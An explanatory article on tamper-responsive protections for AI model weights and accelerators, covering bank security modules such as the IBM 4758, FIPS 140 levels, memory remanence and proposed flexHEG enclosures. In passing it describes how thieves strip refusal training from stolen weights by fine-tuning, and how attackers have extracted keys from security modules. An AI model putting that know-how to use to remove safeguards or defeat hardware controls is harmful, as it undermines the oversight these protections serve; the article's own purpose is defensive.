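# Tamper-responsive protections for AI model weights and safeguards

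## What a tamper response is and what it can protect

A tamper response is an automatic action that a device or program takes when it detects that someone has handled, copied or altered it. For example, banks keep the cryptographic keys for card payments in security modules, sealed devices that use the keys on request but never release them. Some of these modules erase their keys if someone breaks the seal. Researchers and policy analysts have proposed similar mechanisms for artificial intelligence, to protect trained models from theft and to control what people do with models and chips they already hold.

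A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training runs on accelerators, chips built for AI work, such as the GPUs in data centres. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security firm Irregular and others, puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model without repeating the research.

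Someone who steals model weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. Unlike a stolen painting, a plain copy of the weights can't be recalled, because recovering one disk doesn't show how many other copies exist.

Theft also undoes a model's safeguards, the components that limit what a deployed model will do. Some safeguards are separate programs, such as a classifier that screens inputs and outputs, and a thief who takes only the weights leaves them behind. Others, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, exist only in the weights. A thief can remove these by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data. According to Gekker and colleagues, this takes relatively few examples and leaves the model's full capabilities intact. A clever prompt may produce bad behaviour for a while, but fine-tuning a stolen copy produces an unrestricted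 model that the thief can pass on.

Protection therefore has to work before an unencrypted copy gets out. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes one strategy as accepting that people can copy weights and making the copies useless without authorised hardware. Encryption partly achieves this, but the operator has to decrypt the weights to use them, which puts a readable copy in the accelerator's memory. Tamper responses are mostly meant to protect that copy and the decryption key.

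### The vocabulary

Writers on the subject use its terms loosely, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers workable definitions. "Anti-tamper" covers anything that makes physical tampering harder. A tamper-proof measure makes tampering impossible for every relevant attacker, given that attacker's skills and budget. A tamper-resistant measure makes the attack too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not prevent it. A "tamper-respondent" measure (most people write "tamper-responsive") acts after tampering is detected, for example by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure.

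"Tamper-proof" and "tamper-resistant" are points on a single scale, which measures the resources a successful attack requires. Calling a box tamper-proof means little without specifying which attackers it is meant to withstand. The agenda by Gekker and colleagues uses the terms loosely, calling for a "tamper-proof" module for weights in a heading but describing the module's boundary as tamper-resistant in the text beneath it.

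Tamper evidence, such as a seal, is useful only if someone inspects it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, therefore treats it as possibly sufficient where occasional physical inspections can take place. A tamper-responsive device has to act with nobody there. One product can combine tamper evidence, tamper response and a hard casing.

### Sensor, rule and response

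Every tamper-responsive design needs a sensor, a rule for deciding, and a response.

O'Gara and colleagues list several candidate sensors for chip enclosures. An active mesh would register intrusion into the casing, and another sensor would monitor the enclosure's capacitance and resistance. A third would broadcast radio waves inside the box and measure their reflections, which a breach would probably change. Software usually detects tampering by computing a short digital fingerprint of a file or program and comparing it with the expected value. *Tessera* (2026), a design for streaming encrypted weights into the chips of edge devices, proposes such a check as future work. A tree of fingerprints would lead up to a single value inside a protected area of the chip, and a mismatch anywhere in the tree would halt the transfer before corrupted weights reached the processor.

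Checking a fingerprint is simple because two values either match or don't. A physical measurement has to be judged against a threshold, and readings drift with heat, vibration and age. A tight threshold produces more false triggers, which are responses to attacks that haven't happened, while a loose one makes it easier for a patient attacker to avoid detection. The threshold is especially hard to choose for AI accelerators. These chips draw hundreds of watts, while O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the existing research on tamper protection concerns low-power smart cards and microcontrollers. They add that an alert rate too small to matter for one chip could still disrupt training in a cluster of thousands.

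The sensor and response also need power, but an attacker may cut it or tamper with the chip while it is unpowered during shipping. One remedy is a battery. Another is an enclosure that acts as a physical unclonable function (PUF), a structure whose random manufacturing variations a circuit measures to produce a secret key. If someone drills through the enclosure while the power is off, the next measurement will be wrong and the circuit cannot reproduce the key. The device doesn't need to erase the key, because it existed only as a property of the intact enclosure. Once the device is running and has derived its key, the same circuitry can switch to active monitoring and delete the key and any decrypted data when it detects a breach.

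### The ladder of responses

Responses differ most in how hard they are to undo.

| Response | What recovery takes |
|---|---|
| Alert | An investigation; the device keeps working |
| Refuse to run | Restoring the approved hardware or software |
| Erase a key that has a backup | Checking the device and loading the key again |
| Erase the only key | Nothing recovers the data; the hardware can take new data |
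| Disable the chip | Replacement, unless the maker built in a way back |
| Destroy the chip | Replacement |

Secure Boot, a common feature that keeps a chip from starting if its firmware is not authentic, is on the second rung. For the fifth rung, O'Gara and colleagues mention blowing fuses inside the chip or deleting calibration constants that its input and output circuits need. Their ideas for the last rung include nanothermite, a thin layer of reactive particles on the silicon's surface that a capacitor inside the enclosure would ignite.

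How severe a tamper response is can depend on whether anyone can replace what it erases. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing the key that a GPU needs to boot. The owner can get the GPU repaired if the manufacturer is able to load a new key, but if nobody can, the chip is permanently unusable.

Responses more severe than erasing the key add little to the secrecy of weights. Once a device has erased its key, a thief who has carried it off cannot read the weights, whether or not the owner keeps a spare key in a vault and whether or not the chip still works. Disabling or destroying the chip makes sense mainly when the chip itself needs protecting, for instance because a smuggler could otherwise use it for a different model. A spare key lets the owner recover from a false trigger after an interruption. Without one, the device's copy of the weights is permanently lost, and so is the model if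 there was no other copy. However, a thief could also steal the spare key.

### Why erasing a short key is enough, and when it isn't

A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each fills a terabyte. A drive that writes two gigabytes a second would need more than eight minutes to overwrite it, which gives an attacker who already has the casing open time to interrupt the process. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, so it can be overwritten much faster.

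If the device stores the weights only in encrypted form, erasing the 32-byte key has the same effect as erasing the terabyte of weights. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this cryptographic erase, and the July 2025 draft of its guideline on wiping storage media says that it typically takes a fraction of a second. The encrypted data stays on the device, and an attacker can read it by either breaking the encryption method or finding the key, so the protection depends on whichever is easier. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, which is too many to try. Overwriting the weights instead could leave some of them behind, because flash drives keep spare cells that ordinary write commands may never reach.

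Erasing keys is called zeroization. Designers can further reduce what the device must erase by encrypting the weights with one key and encrypting that key with a second, "wrapping" key. The device then needs to erase only the wrapping key, provided that no unwrapped copy of the first key survives.

In the draft, NIST advises against relying on cryptographic erase if sensitive data was on the device before encryption was switched on, or if nobody knows whether it was. Every copy of the key must also be destroyed, because a backup or a copy that a third party holds in escrow could later unlock the data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the final version published in September 2025, adds guidance on when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable, according to NIST (2025).

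These conditions are hard for AI developers to meet. During training, engineers save intermediate copies of the weights and move them between machines. If one of those copies remains unencrypted on a researcher's drive, or a partner company has a copy, erasing the sealed device does not keep the weights secret. The response must also clear the device's working memory, which holds the decrypted weights, and it cannot help if an attacker copied them before the sensor fired.

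An intruder who steals weights over the network doesn't open the casing or disturb a physical sensor. The usual defence against this is confidential computing, which runs software in a hardware-isolated, encrypted environment that the machine's operator cannot read. Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if compromised. They also describe how an outsider can imitate a model without taking its weights, by querying it many times and training another model on its answers. Tamper responses don't address this method because it involves no tampering.

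### Tamper responses and kill switches

A local tamper response acts on what its own sensor measures, and it can work without a network connection. A kill switch lets another party disable a device or model, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

The operating licence that CNAS proposes for AI chips shows the difference. A security module on the chip would stop it from working unless it held a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the licence specifies how much computation the chip may perform. It carries the provider's cryptographic signature, the identity number of one chip, and a serial number that prevents reuse. Such a chip would stop working if the licensor declined to renew the licence, even if nobody had touched the chip.

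The same hardware can perform both functions. The module in the CNAS proposal would also block a chip whose firmware was invalid or out of date. Checking that the firmware is genuine tests the condition of the device, whereas the licence check gives an outsider a continuing say over it. Requiring current firmware also does this to some degree, because somebody else decides what counts as current. An owner has to trust the sensor and the rule to accept a tamper response, and must also trust the licensor's future policy and security to accept a kill switch. The licensor's security matters because attackers might misuse enforcement mechanisms to disrupt legitimate work, as O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge.

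Both kinds of system often rely on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. A remote party can check the signature before taking an irreversible step, such as releasing the key to encrypted weights.

### Three levels of adversary

How strong these protections must be depends on who is attacking. CNAS distinguishes three contexts, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

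Tamper evidence can deter the first two sorts of attacker, provided that inspections happen, but not the third. Weight theft is close to the third case even when the thief would prefer secrecy, because finding a broken seal a month later does not bring the copy back. A seal may be enough to deter a government that has promised to limit its training runs, because it could lose the agreement if it were caught. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which sets out projects for chips that could enforce agreed rules, makes a similar division. It proposes a best-effort tamper-evident enclosure that could be in use within one to three years, and possibly a separate project on tamper-responsive enclosures able to withstand an overt attack by a state, if promising approaches turn up.

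Whether they will is uncertain. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the field's unsolved problems. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could make the hardware secure enough with 18 months to four years of work. Two and a half years later Gekker and colleagues gave the same range for resistance to state-level attackers. Both figures estimate how much work is needed, so the lack of change may mean only that few firms have begun. Gekker and colleagues also note that FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic modules, provides a foundation but was not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind.

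## Security modules that erase their keys

Armed forces were destroying keys to prevent their capture long before anyone built an electronic security module. *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes several methods. Navies weighted codebooks so that they would sink if thrown overboard. Russian one-time pads, sheets of key material for a single use, were made of cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously. One American wartime cipher machine carried thermite charges. These methods all required someone to act in time, and attackers who struck by surprise often captured the keys intact. Designers therefore built some mechanical cipher machines to erase their key settings when someone opened the case, and early electronic devices worked the same way.

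Banks took up the idea in the 1970s to protect cash-machine customers' PINs. They doubted that commercial operating systems could keep PINs secret, especially from bank staff, so they moved PIN processing into separate sealed computers. In the first of these, the key memory drew its power through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. Maintenance crews had to open the lid to change the batteries, and bank staff reloaded the keys afterward.

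Lid switches don't stop someone who cuts through the side of the case. Manufacturers added photocells and tilt switches, but a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000 the better products kept the batteries and other serviceable parts outside a core cast in solid epoxy. According to Anderson, a patient attacker left alone with the device could still scrape the epoxy away with a knife and reach the chips. The most expensive products therefore surrounded the core with a barrier that detected damage to itself.

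### Inside the IBM 4758

The best-documented example is the IBM 4758, a card that plugs into a server and went on sale in August 1997. It contains its own small computer, with a 66 MHz processor, encryption circuits, working memory, flash memory for programs and a little battery-backed memory for keys. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998), written by two of the card's designers, describes how its defences work together.

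The sensing barrier is a mesh of fine conducting lines on flexible sheets, which IBM folds around the computer like gift wrap. A thin flat cable exits between the folds, because an ordinary connector would need a hole. A monitoring circuit continuously measures the lines. Cutting a line interrupts its current, a probe may short two lines together, and lesser damage changes their conductivity. The sheets lie in several layers, and the circuit also detects accidental contact between layers.

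IBM then embeds the wrapped package in a potting compound, a material that sets solid around it. The conducting lines are made of a non-metallic material that closely resembles the potting, so they are hard to find and the potting is nearly impossible to remove without disturbing them. Earlier IBM prototypes used loops of metal wire in epoxy. Anderson explains that an attacker could expose the wires by slow erosion and then bridge them. In 2018 the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose a battery-powered chip protected in that older way.

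An attacker might also try to make the device malfunction without touching the mesh. The 4758 has other sensors to guard against this, but only some of the conditions they detect trigger erasure.

| Condition | Response of the 4758 |
|---|---|
| Mesh cut, shorted or altered | Erase the keys |
| Temperature below a preset limit | Erase the keys |
| Temperature above the operating limit | Hold the processor in reset until it cools |
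| Temperature above the storage limit | Erase the keys |
| Supply voltage too low | Hold the processor in reset until the voltage recovers |
| Supply voltage above the specified maximum | Erase the keys |
| Significant ionising radiation | Erase the keys |
| Irregular external clock signal | Rely on internally generated clocks |

The module can't treat low voltage as an attack, because the voltage drops whenever someone switches off the server. Overheating has an intermediate stage for a similar reason. The processor may malfunction when hot, but stopping it is enough until the temperature passes the storage limit.

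A circuit erases the keys without involving the processor by connecting the key memory's power line to ground, which engineers call crowbarring. At the same time, it isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, since current entering through them could preserve the contents. The rest of the device stops. Having the processor overwrite the keys would be slower and would work only if the processor were still running properly. When the card has no external power, the detection circuit runs on the same battery that preserves the keys, so disconnecting the battery to disable the sensors also erases the keys.

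Erasure clears the key memory and the working memory but not the flash. If a program has more secrets than the key memory can hold, it stores them encrypted in flash or on the server's disk and keeps only their key in the protected memory, as with encrypted model weights.

Sealing a computer in this way traps heat, which limits how much processing power designers can put inside. IBM's *PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4801, CCIN 4758)* lists the device's typical power consumption as 7.2 watts, a small fraction of what an enclosure for an AI chip would have to dissipate.

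### Why data can linger in memory

A memory chip can retain data for a time after its power is cut. This effect is called memory remanence, and it is the reason for several of the sensors.

The 4758 keeps its keys in static RAM, where each bit is a small circuit that stays in one of two states while it has power. Without power the state fades, but cold slows the process. Below about −20°C the contents can last several seconds, according to Anderson, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen they can last minutes. A thief could chill the module, remove its power, cut through the mesh and move the memory chips to a test rig. Crowbarring, which grounds the power line, does not erase a chip that is cold enough. The module therefore treats low temperature as an attack and erases its keys before the memory gets cold enough to retain them without power.

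A memory cell that holds the same value for years can also acquire a lasting bias towards it. One security module had used the same master keys for several years, and when it was next switched on, about 90 per cent of the relevant bits returned to their old values. That is enough to recover a 56-bit key, the length used in the DES cipher that banks relied on for decades. If six of the recovered bits are wrong and the attacker does not know which six, there are 56!/(6! × 50!), or about 32 million, combinations to try, compared with about 7 × 10^16 possible keys. A computer can easily try that many. The 4758's software counters the bias by inverting the stored bits at intervals, so that no cell holds one value for too long.

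Radiation can also make data persist in static RAM, which is why the module has a radiation sensor. Flash memory is also a poor place to store keys. In 2005, Skorobogatov recovered data from the flash memory of small processors after it had been erased several times.

How long data persists varies between chips, and designers cannot easily predict it. Anderson warns that a product may pass a remanence test and then fail it with the same make of memory chip bought a year later, because remanence doesn't matter to the chip's manufacturer. A cautious designer will set the temperature limit well above the temperature at which remanence becomes a problem, although this causes more false triggers.

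### The four levels of FIPS 140

Few buyers can test any of this themselves, so many rely on FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Independent laboratories test products against the standard, and NIST's validation programme issues certificates. The physical requirements rise across the standard's four levels as follows.

- Level 1 requires production-quality components but no special physical protection.
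- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as a seal or coating that shows damage, or a lock that resists picking.
- Level 3 requires a strong enclosure or hard potting. If the module has a removable cover or a door, opening it must erase the unencrypted keys.
- Level 4 requires a complete envelope that is very likely to detect penetration from any direction and that erases the keys immediately. The module must also withstand, or respond to, abnormal temperatures and voltages.

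A level 3 module cast in a solid block, with no cover to open, may therefore have no tamper response. IBM engineers originally proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the lowest three and the highest. Anderson considers the resulting gap between levels 3 and 4 huge. Experts could often break level 3 devices easily, and many of the better commercial products aimed for an unofficial "level 3.5".

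Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the 4758 earned the first level 4 certificate. A different model, the 4758-013, reached only level 3 in November 1999. The certificate record hosted by Cryptsoft lists that model at level 4 for its specification and interfaces but level 3 for physical security, with additional environmental protection.

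Level 4 devices have always been rare. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted four on sale in 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. That count is now out of date because NIST set 21 September 2026 as the end date for all certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. The security company Keyfactor reports in *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* that all remaining certificates moved to a historical list that day. They included level 4 certificates for at least two IBM products, the 4769, according to sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*, and the newer 4770, whose expiry date appears in NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023). The older 4767 was already on the historical list.

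Replacement certificates for the 4770 were still pending at the end of November 2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* then showed two versions of it under review for FIPS 140-3 but did not give the level IBM was seeking. Private Machines did not appear there or on NIST's *IUT list*, which covers products still in laboratory testing, although both lists hide a few entries. Neither list includes completed validations, so Private Machines or another maker may hold a current level 4 certificate. Some products certainly hold current level 3 certificates, including one that Utimaco announced in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. The lapse in IBM's certification restricts what US agencies can buy for new systems, but it does not make the hardware weaker.

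### Breaks that went through the software

From 2000 to 2005, Anderson and his students at Cambridge put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758. They extracted keys by other means but never found a way through its hardware. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* likewise reported no known physical attack.

Most banks ran an IBM program called CCA on the module. It accepted commands from the server, such as checking a PIN or importing a key, and had to stay compatible with older equipment. Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond discovered that a programmer with access to the server could obtain PINs or keys by sending the module certain combinations of commands. This left the mesh intact and the temperature and voltage normal, so the sensors could not detect it.

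Products from other manufacturers failed in similar ways. Researchers studying the Luna CA3 module's software found a hidden way to authorise the export of live keys with an unauthenticated key. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune exploited a programming error in a Gemalto module to install firmware that could download all the module's secrets. Such flaws are hard to eliminate because the software keeps changing. Visa periodically required new operations to support new payment features, and these could introduce the same weakness into every bank's modules. Some banks now put firewalls in front of their security modules. Critics of FIPS 140 pointed out that it did not cover attacks on a module's commands or programming errors like the one Campana and Bédrune exploited, so a high rating was little guide to this risk.

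A capable university group had several years to break the 4758's physical protections and failed, which is better evidence than most security products can offer. But a state agency that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly reports that nobody has publicly broken the current level 4 devices and that their resistance to state-backed attackers is unclear. Manufacturers also publish few details of their protections, which makes them harder to judge independently.

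### How a card destroys itself by accident

A cold warehouse can set off the tamper sensors even in an enclosure that resists expert attackers. IBM (2021) warns in its installation manual for the 4769 that if "tampering or accident" triggers any sensor, the card erases everything in its protected memory, including a device key that IBM installs at the factory. Without that key the card can't operate, and there is no way to recover it.

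IBM chose to make the loss of the device key permanent. Smith and Weingart explain that the key lets a distant party confirm that a card is genuine and untampered. Once it is gone, the manufacturer has to decide whether the card erased its key without being attacked, or whether an attacker opened, modified and reassembled it. The designers feared that a well-funded attacker could rebuild a card well enough to pass inspection. They devised a procedure for reviving erased cards, which would wipe any remaining secrets and issue a new certificate that could mark the card as revived. IBM's support team decided not to offer it, because the two cases were too hard to tell apart and a mistake was too risky.

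Shipping can cause a card to erase its keys because the sensors are active from the moment it leaves the factory. Loading the device key at the customer's site would avoid this, but an attacker could then modify the card in transit. For the 4764, another model in the line, IBM set a minimum shipping temperature of −15°C and specified an insulated box with gel packs. The 4769 has a shipping limit of −34°C but a storage limit of +1°C, probably because the lower figure assumes the protective packaging. An aircraft hold can reach −40°C, which is colder than either shipping limit. Anderson reports that his group bought security modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived.

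Changing the battery is another hazard. On the 4769, the low-battery warning comes at 2.75 volts, and the battery counts as dead below 2.0 volts. A technician who removes a battery without supplying backup power can lose everything in the protected memory. The manual's procedure is to power the card through a USB cable, swap the two batteries one at a time, and make sure each is the right way round. For the 4764, IBM warns that letting the circuits touch a metal tool or other conductive surface can make the card permanently inoperable, because the batteries keep it powered outside the server.

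Movement was a risk mainly for older modules with tilt switches, which cannot distinguish an office move from a theft. Vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference can also cause problems. IBM's packing advice for the 4769 covers knocks and vibration as sources of physical damage, not as triggers for key erasure. According to the manual, the card has no X-ray sensor, so airport scanners should not trigger it.

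Anderson and the IBM manuals show that false triggers happen and what causes them, but they don't give a rate for any of these accidents or the number of cards lost for each real attack.

### Backups split among custodians

Banks can tolerate this because the erased card rarely holds the only copy of anything important. A 4769 in service contains IBM's device key and the bank's own master key, which protects the bank's other keys. The device key is irreplaceable, so a bank that loses it must replace the card. If the bank has backed up its master key, it can load that key into the new card and still read its data after some hours without service. IBM tells customers to erase a card before disposing of it, and gives the steps in *Disabling the cryptographic coprocessor on a type 4764 card*.

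A backup in one place would defeat the purpose of the sealed module, since anyone who found it would have the master key. Early modules had this weakness because their keys were stored on memory chips that an employee could pocket, or on paper that anyone could copy. Banks responded by dividing the key into two or three components and giving each to a different department to keep in its own safe.

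Modules usually combine key components with exclusive-or (⊕). If three custodians hold random numbers A, B and C, each as long as the key, the module computes the key K = A ⊕ B ⊕ C, setting each bit of K to 1 if an odd number of the corresponding bits are 1. Someone who knows A and B but not C learns nothing about K, because every possible K is still consistent with some value of C. But losing any one component makes the backup useless. Threshold schemes avoid this by letting, for example, any two of three custodians rebuild the key.

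The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the custodians keeping their components apart, and Anderson found that many did not. After a repair, each custodian was supposed to type in one component personally. Some managers thought typing was beneath them and handed all the components to the maintenance engineer. In one case, a dishonest engineer had the custodians enter their components through a laptop that recorded every keystroke. Anderson also found paper master keys for a cash machine in a branch's correspondence file, where any member of staff could read them. A false trigger therefore creates a security risk in addition to the expense of a new card and a few hours of downtime, because each reload brings the components of the master key out of their safes and gives somebody another chance to copy them.

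## Sealed enclosures for AI accelerators

An enclosure for an AI accelerator could use the same kinds of sensors as a bank's security module, but it would have to protect a much hotter and more expensive device. Banks seal their modules against thieves and dishonest staff, while some designs for AI chips treat the owner as the possible attacker, because they are meant to hold the owner to a promise about how the chips will run.

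The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is one such design. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* as a way for rival states to make agreements about AI without an inspector they all trust. Petrie and Aarne worked through the engineering in April 2025 in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned.

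### How a flexHEG would work

A flexHEG puts an accelerator and its memory inside a secure enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors what the accelerator computes. In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor, an arrangement called an interlock. The processor can then block a computation that breaks a rule and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure.

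If several governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, guarantee processors could enforce the limit. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, which exchange intermediate results. Each accelerator's guarantee processor would count the arithmetic operations behind a result and attach a signed record of the total when the result moved to another accelerator. The processor there would add up the records it received and block any step that would take the total over the limit. At the end of training, a processor could sign a statement that the model had stayed within the limit, and an inspector could check the signature without seeing the model, training data or code. Petrie and colleagues leave some details open, including how to avoid counting shared steps twice.

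Firmware updates could change the rules after the chips were in use. The processor would accept an update only if a set number of named parties had signed it, for example five governments out of seven. The designers also consider making chips stop working if their owners fail to install updates, which would add a kill switch to the tamper response.

Without the enclosure, an owner could disconnect the guarantee processor, feed it false readings, or copy its signing key and forge statements.

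Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator chip would make it hardest to bypass, but this would take years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the processor and enclosure to finished accelerators would be quicker, but smugglers could divert bare chips before they were enclosed, unless the manufacturer made each chip work only with its own guarantee processor.

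The designers also guess that buyers would accept flexHEGs adding 1 to 2 per cent to costs in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required them, and 20 per cent with strong political backing.

### Detecting a breach

Several of the proposed enclosures would contain a conducting mesh like the one in the IBM 4758. A circuit can measure the mesh's resistance, as the 4758 does, or its capacitance, which is how much charge neighbouring conductors hold at a given voltage. For two flat plates, capacitance equals εA/d, where A is the plates' area, d is the distance between them, and ε depends on the material in the gap. Bending the wall changes d, drilling removes some of the material, and a metal tool nearby disturbs the electric field. A capacitance sensor can therefore detect a tool before it touches a track.

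Radio sensing monitors the space inside the box instead of its walls. A circuit stores the pattern of reflections from the intact enclosure and compares later readings with it, so a probe pushed through an air vent should change the readings. Researchers used only metal probes to test the prototype that the flexHEG designers cite. Glass and plastic reflect radio waves less strongly than metal, so those tests don't show whether the method would detect a non-metallic tool. Fans inside the box might also disturb the pattern.

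An attacker may also try to make the chip malfunction without breaching the walls, using a laser, radiation or a voltage glitch (a brief change in the power supply timed to disrupt one step of a program). Each of these needs its own sensor. The designers would also measure how fast the temperature changes, because a sudden drop could mean that someone is chilling the memory to preserve its contents. The temperature at any one moment reveals little, since an accelerator warms and cools with its workload.

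*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends spreading sensors around the enclosure and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one circuit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that different mechanisms could also check and trigger one another, which would stop attackers from studying them one at a time. But each sensor that can act alone raises the chance of a false trigger. If each of ten independent sensors has a 0.1 per cent chance of misfiring in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1 per cent.

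Active sensing of this kind can respond within milliseconds, but it needs a battery whenever the accelerator is unplugged. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, losing battery power triggers the tamper response, because an attacker could otherwise wait for the battery to run down. A flat battery would therefore damage the accelerator as much as drilling through the enclosure wall would.

### Enclosures that produce their own key

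An enclosure that acts as a physical unclonable function (PUF) doesn't need a battery to guard a stored key, because it derives the key from measurements of its wall at each startup. These measurements vary a little with temperature and age, so the circuit has to correct a few errors, but a hole in the wall should cause more errors than the circuit can correct.

The drawback of a PUF enclosure is that generating the key might take seconds, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates. This delay doesn't matter when the device is off, but a running accelerator has decrypted weights in its memory, and an attacker could reach them in a few seconds. The enclosure therefore still needs active sensing while the accelerator is running.

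Using the key also exposes it, because the circuit has to move the measurements through wires and hold them in registers (small stores inside a processor), where an attacker with a microscopic probe or a laser might read them. A "strong" PUF can generate many different keys to avoid exposing the same secret repeatedly, but this doesn't work for stored data, which the device needs the original key to decrypt each time. A better defence is to arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires without first damaging the structure that produces the key.

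Many chips already contain a simpler physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from tiny differences between cells of static memory. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this type does not protect the rest of the chip against tampering. Someone can open the case without changing the memory cells, and the chip will still produce the right key.

### Whether to erase secrets or disable the chip

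The right response to a breach depends on what the attacker wants. If a company keeps its model weights on accelerators in somebody else's data centre, for example, an intruder wants to read them, so the device needs to erase its keys and any decrypted data. The chip doesn't have to be destroyed, but it shouldn't return to service unnoticed, because the intruder may have fitted a probe that would capture the next set of weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each accelerator could send a frequent "all OK" signal, and staff could investigate any that stopped sending it.

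A government that has promised to limit its training runs may later decide to break the promise openly. It owns the accelerators and the models on them, and it can keep copies of its models elsewhere. It wants a chip that runs without the guarantee processor. If tampering only erased the keys, the government would lose little and might still end up with unrestricted hardware. The designers therefore conclude that guarantees about future use need a response that permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can bypass the checks.

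One possible compromise is to encrypt something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware or the settings that tune its circuits, and erase the decryption key. The chip would then be useless but physically intact. But many chips may run the same firmware, so a state with one unencrypted copy could restore every chip it had opened, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. This is less of a problem for weights, because a developer can restrict access to its own model, whereas a chip maker has to support the same firmware across a whole product line.

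Permanent disablement is unnecessary if the agreement only requires a government to show what it has done so far, since inspectors could then rely on tamper evidence. It is also unnecessary for ordinary rule-breaking, because the guarantee processor can block a forbidden computation without damaging anything.

### Ways to disable a chip

The flexHEG designers discuss three main methods. The simplest is overvoltage, in which capacitors inside the enclosure charge during normal operation and discharge into sensitive parts of the chip when a sensor detects tampering. This needs no change to the accelerator, so manufacturers could add it to existing designs.

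The second method uses antifuses, which start as gaps in a circuit and conduct permanently once a high voltage is applied. Chip designers could scatter thousands or millions of them through the accelerator and connect them to essential parts, such as the circuits that multiply numbers, so that those parts stop working when the antifuses begin to conduct. An attacker would then have to reverse a very large number of tiny changes. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and deposit material on a chip, could do this quickly. The method also requires a new chip design, so it can't protect existing accelerators.

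The third option is to burn the chip with a reactive material such as nanothermite. A burned chip is clearly destroyed, and its design would be harder for an attacker to study. But the material complicates manufacturing and could be dangerous if the design is poor. Petrie and colleagues favour methods that create no significant new safety hazards, which counts against this option.

Researchers have already built a chip that can destroy a much smaller target, the circuit that produces its key, called a physical unclonable function (PUF). Harper's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* describes this 3-nanometre test chip from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell. The chip can destroy its PUF in two ways. One applies a raised voltage that pushes metal atoms out of place until gaps open in the wiring, an effect called electromigration. The other applies 2.5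 volts to transistors that normally work below 1 volt, which breaks down their insulation and causes short circuits.

The work was a response to reports that researchers had cloned PUFs based on static memory using an electron microscope. Erasing a key from memory doesn't prevent this, because the PUF can generate the key again, so the PUF circuit itself must be destroyed. For an AI accelerator, this method would protect secrets more thoroughly than zeroization alone, but an attacker could still use the processing circuits unless the chip needed the key to start.

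### Tests with explosives

The most drastic tests so far used explosives. A hardware engineer described them in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, presented at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2025. He argued that destroying the chip gives a stronger guarantee than zeroization, because an adversary with unlimited time could otherwise image the chip, copy its design or extract remaining secrets.

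Of eight trials, four destroyed the chip, one only knocked it loose, and three had no useful effect or an unclear one. The conference paper nevertheless calls the approach reliable, partly because the explosives have a long industrial record. That record shows only that they detonate when they should, and several of these trials left the chip in one piece.

The eight trials also used different arrangements, so the 50 per cent success rate doesn't apply to any particular one. An arrangement that worked once might work nearly always or only occasionally. To be 95 per cent confident that a method succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, an engineer would need 299 successes in a row, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The tests show that an explosion can destroy a GPU beyond analysis, but they don't come close to showing that a product would do so reliably when triggered.

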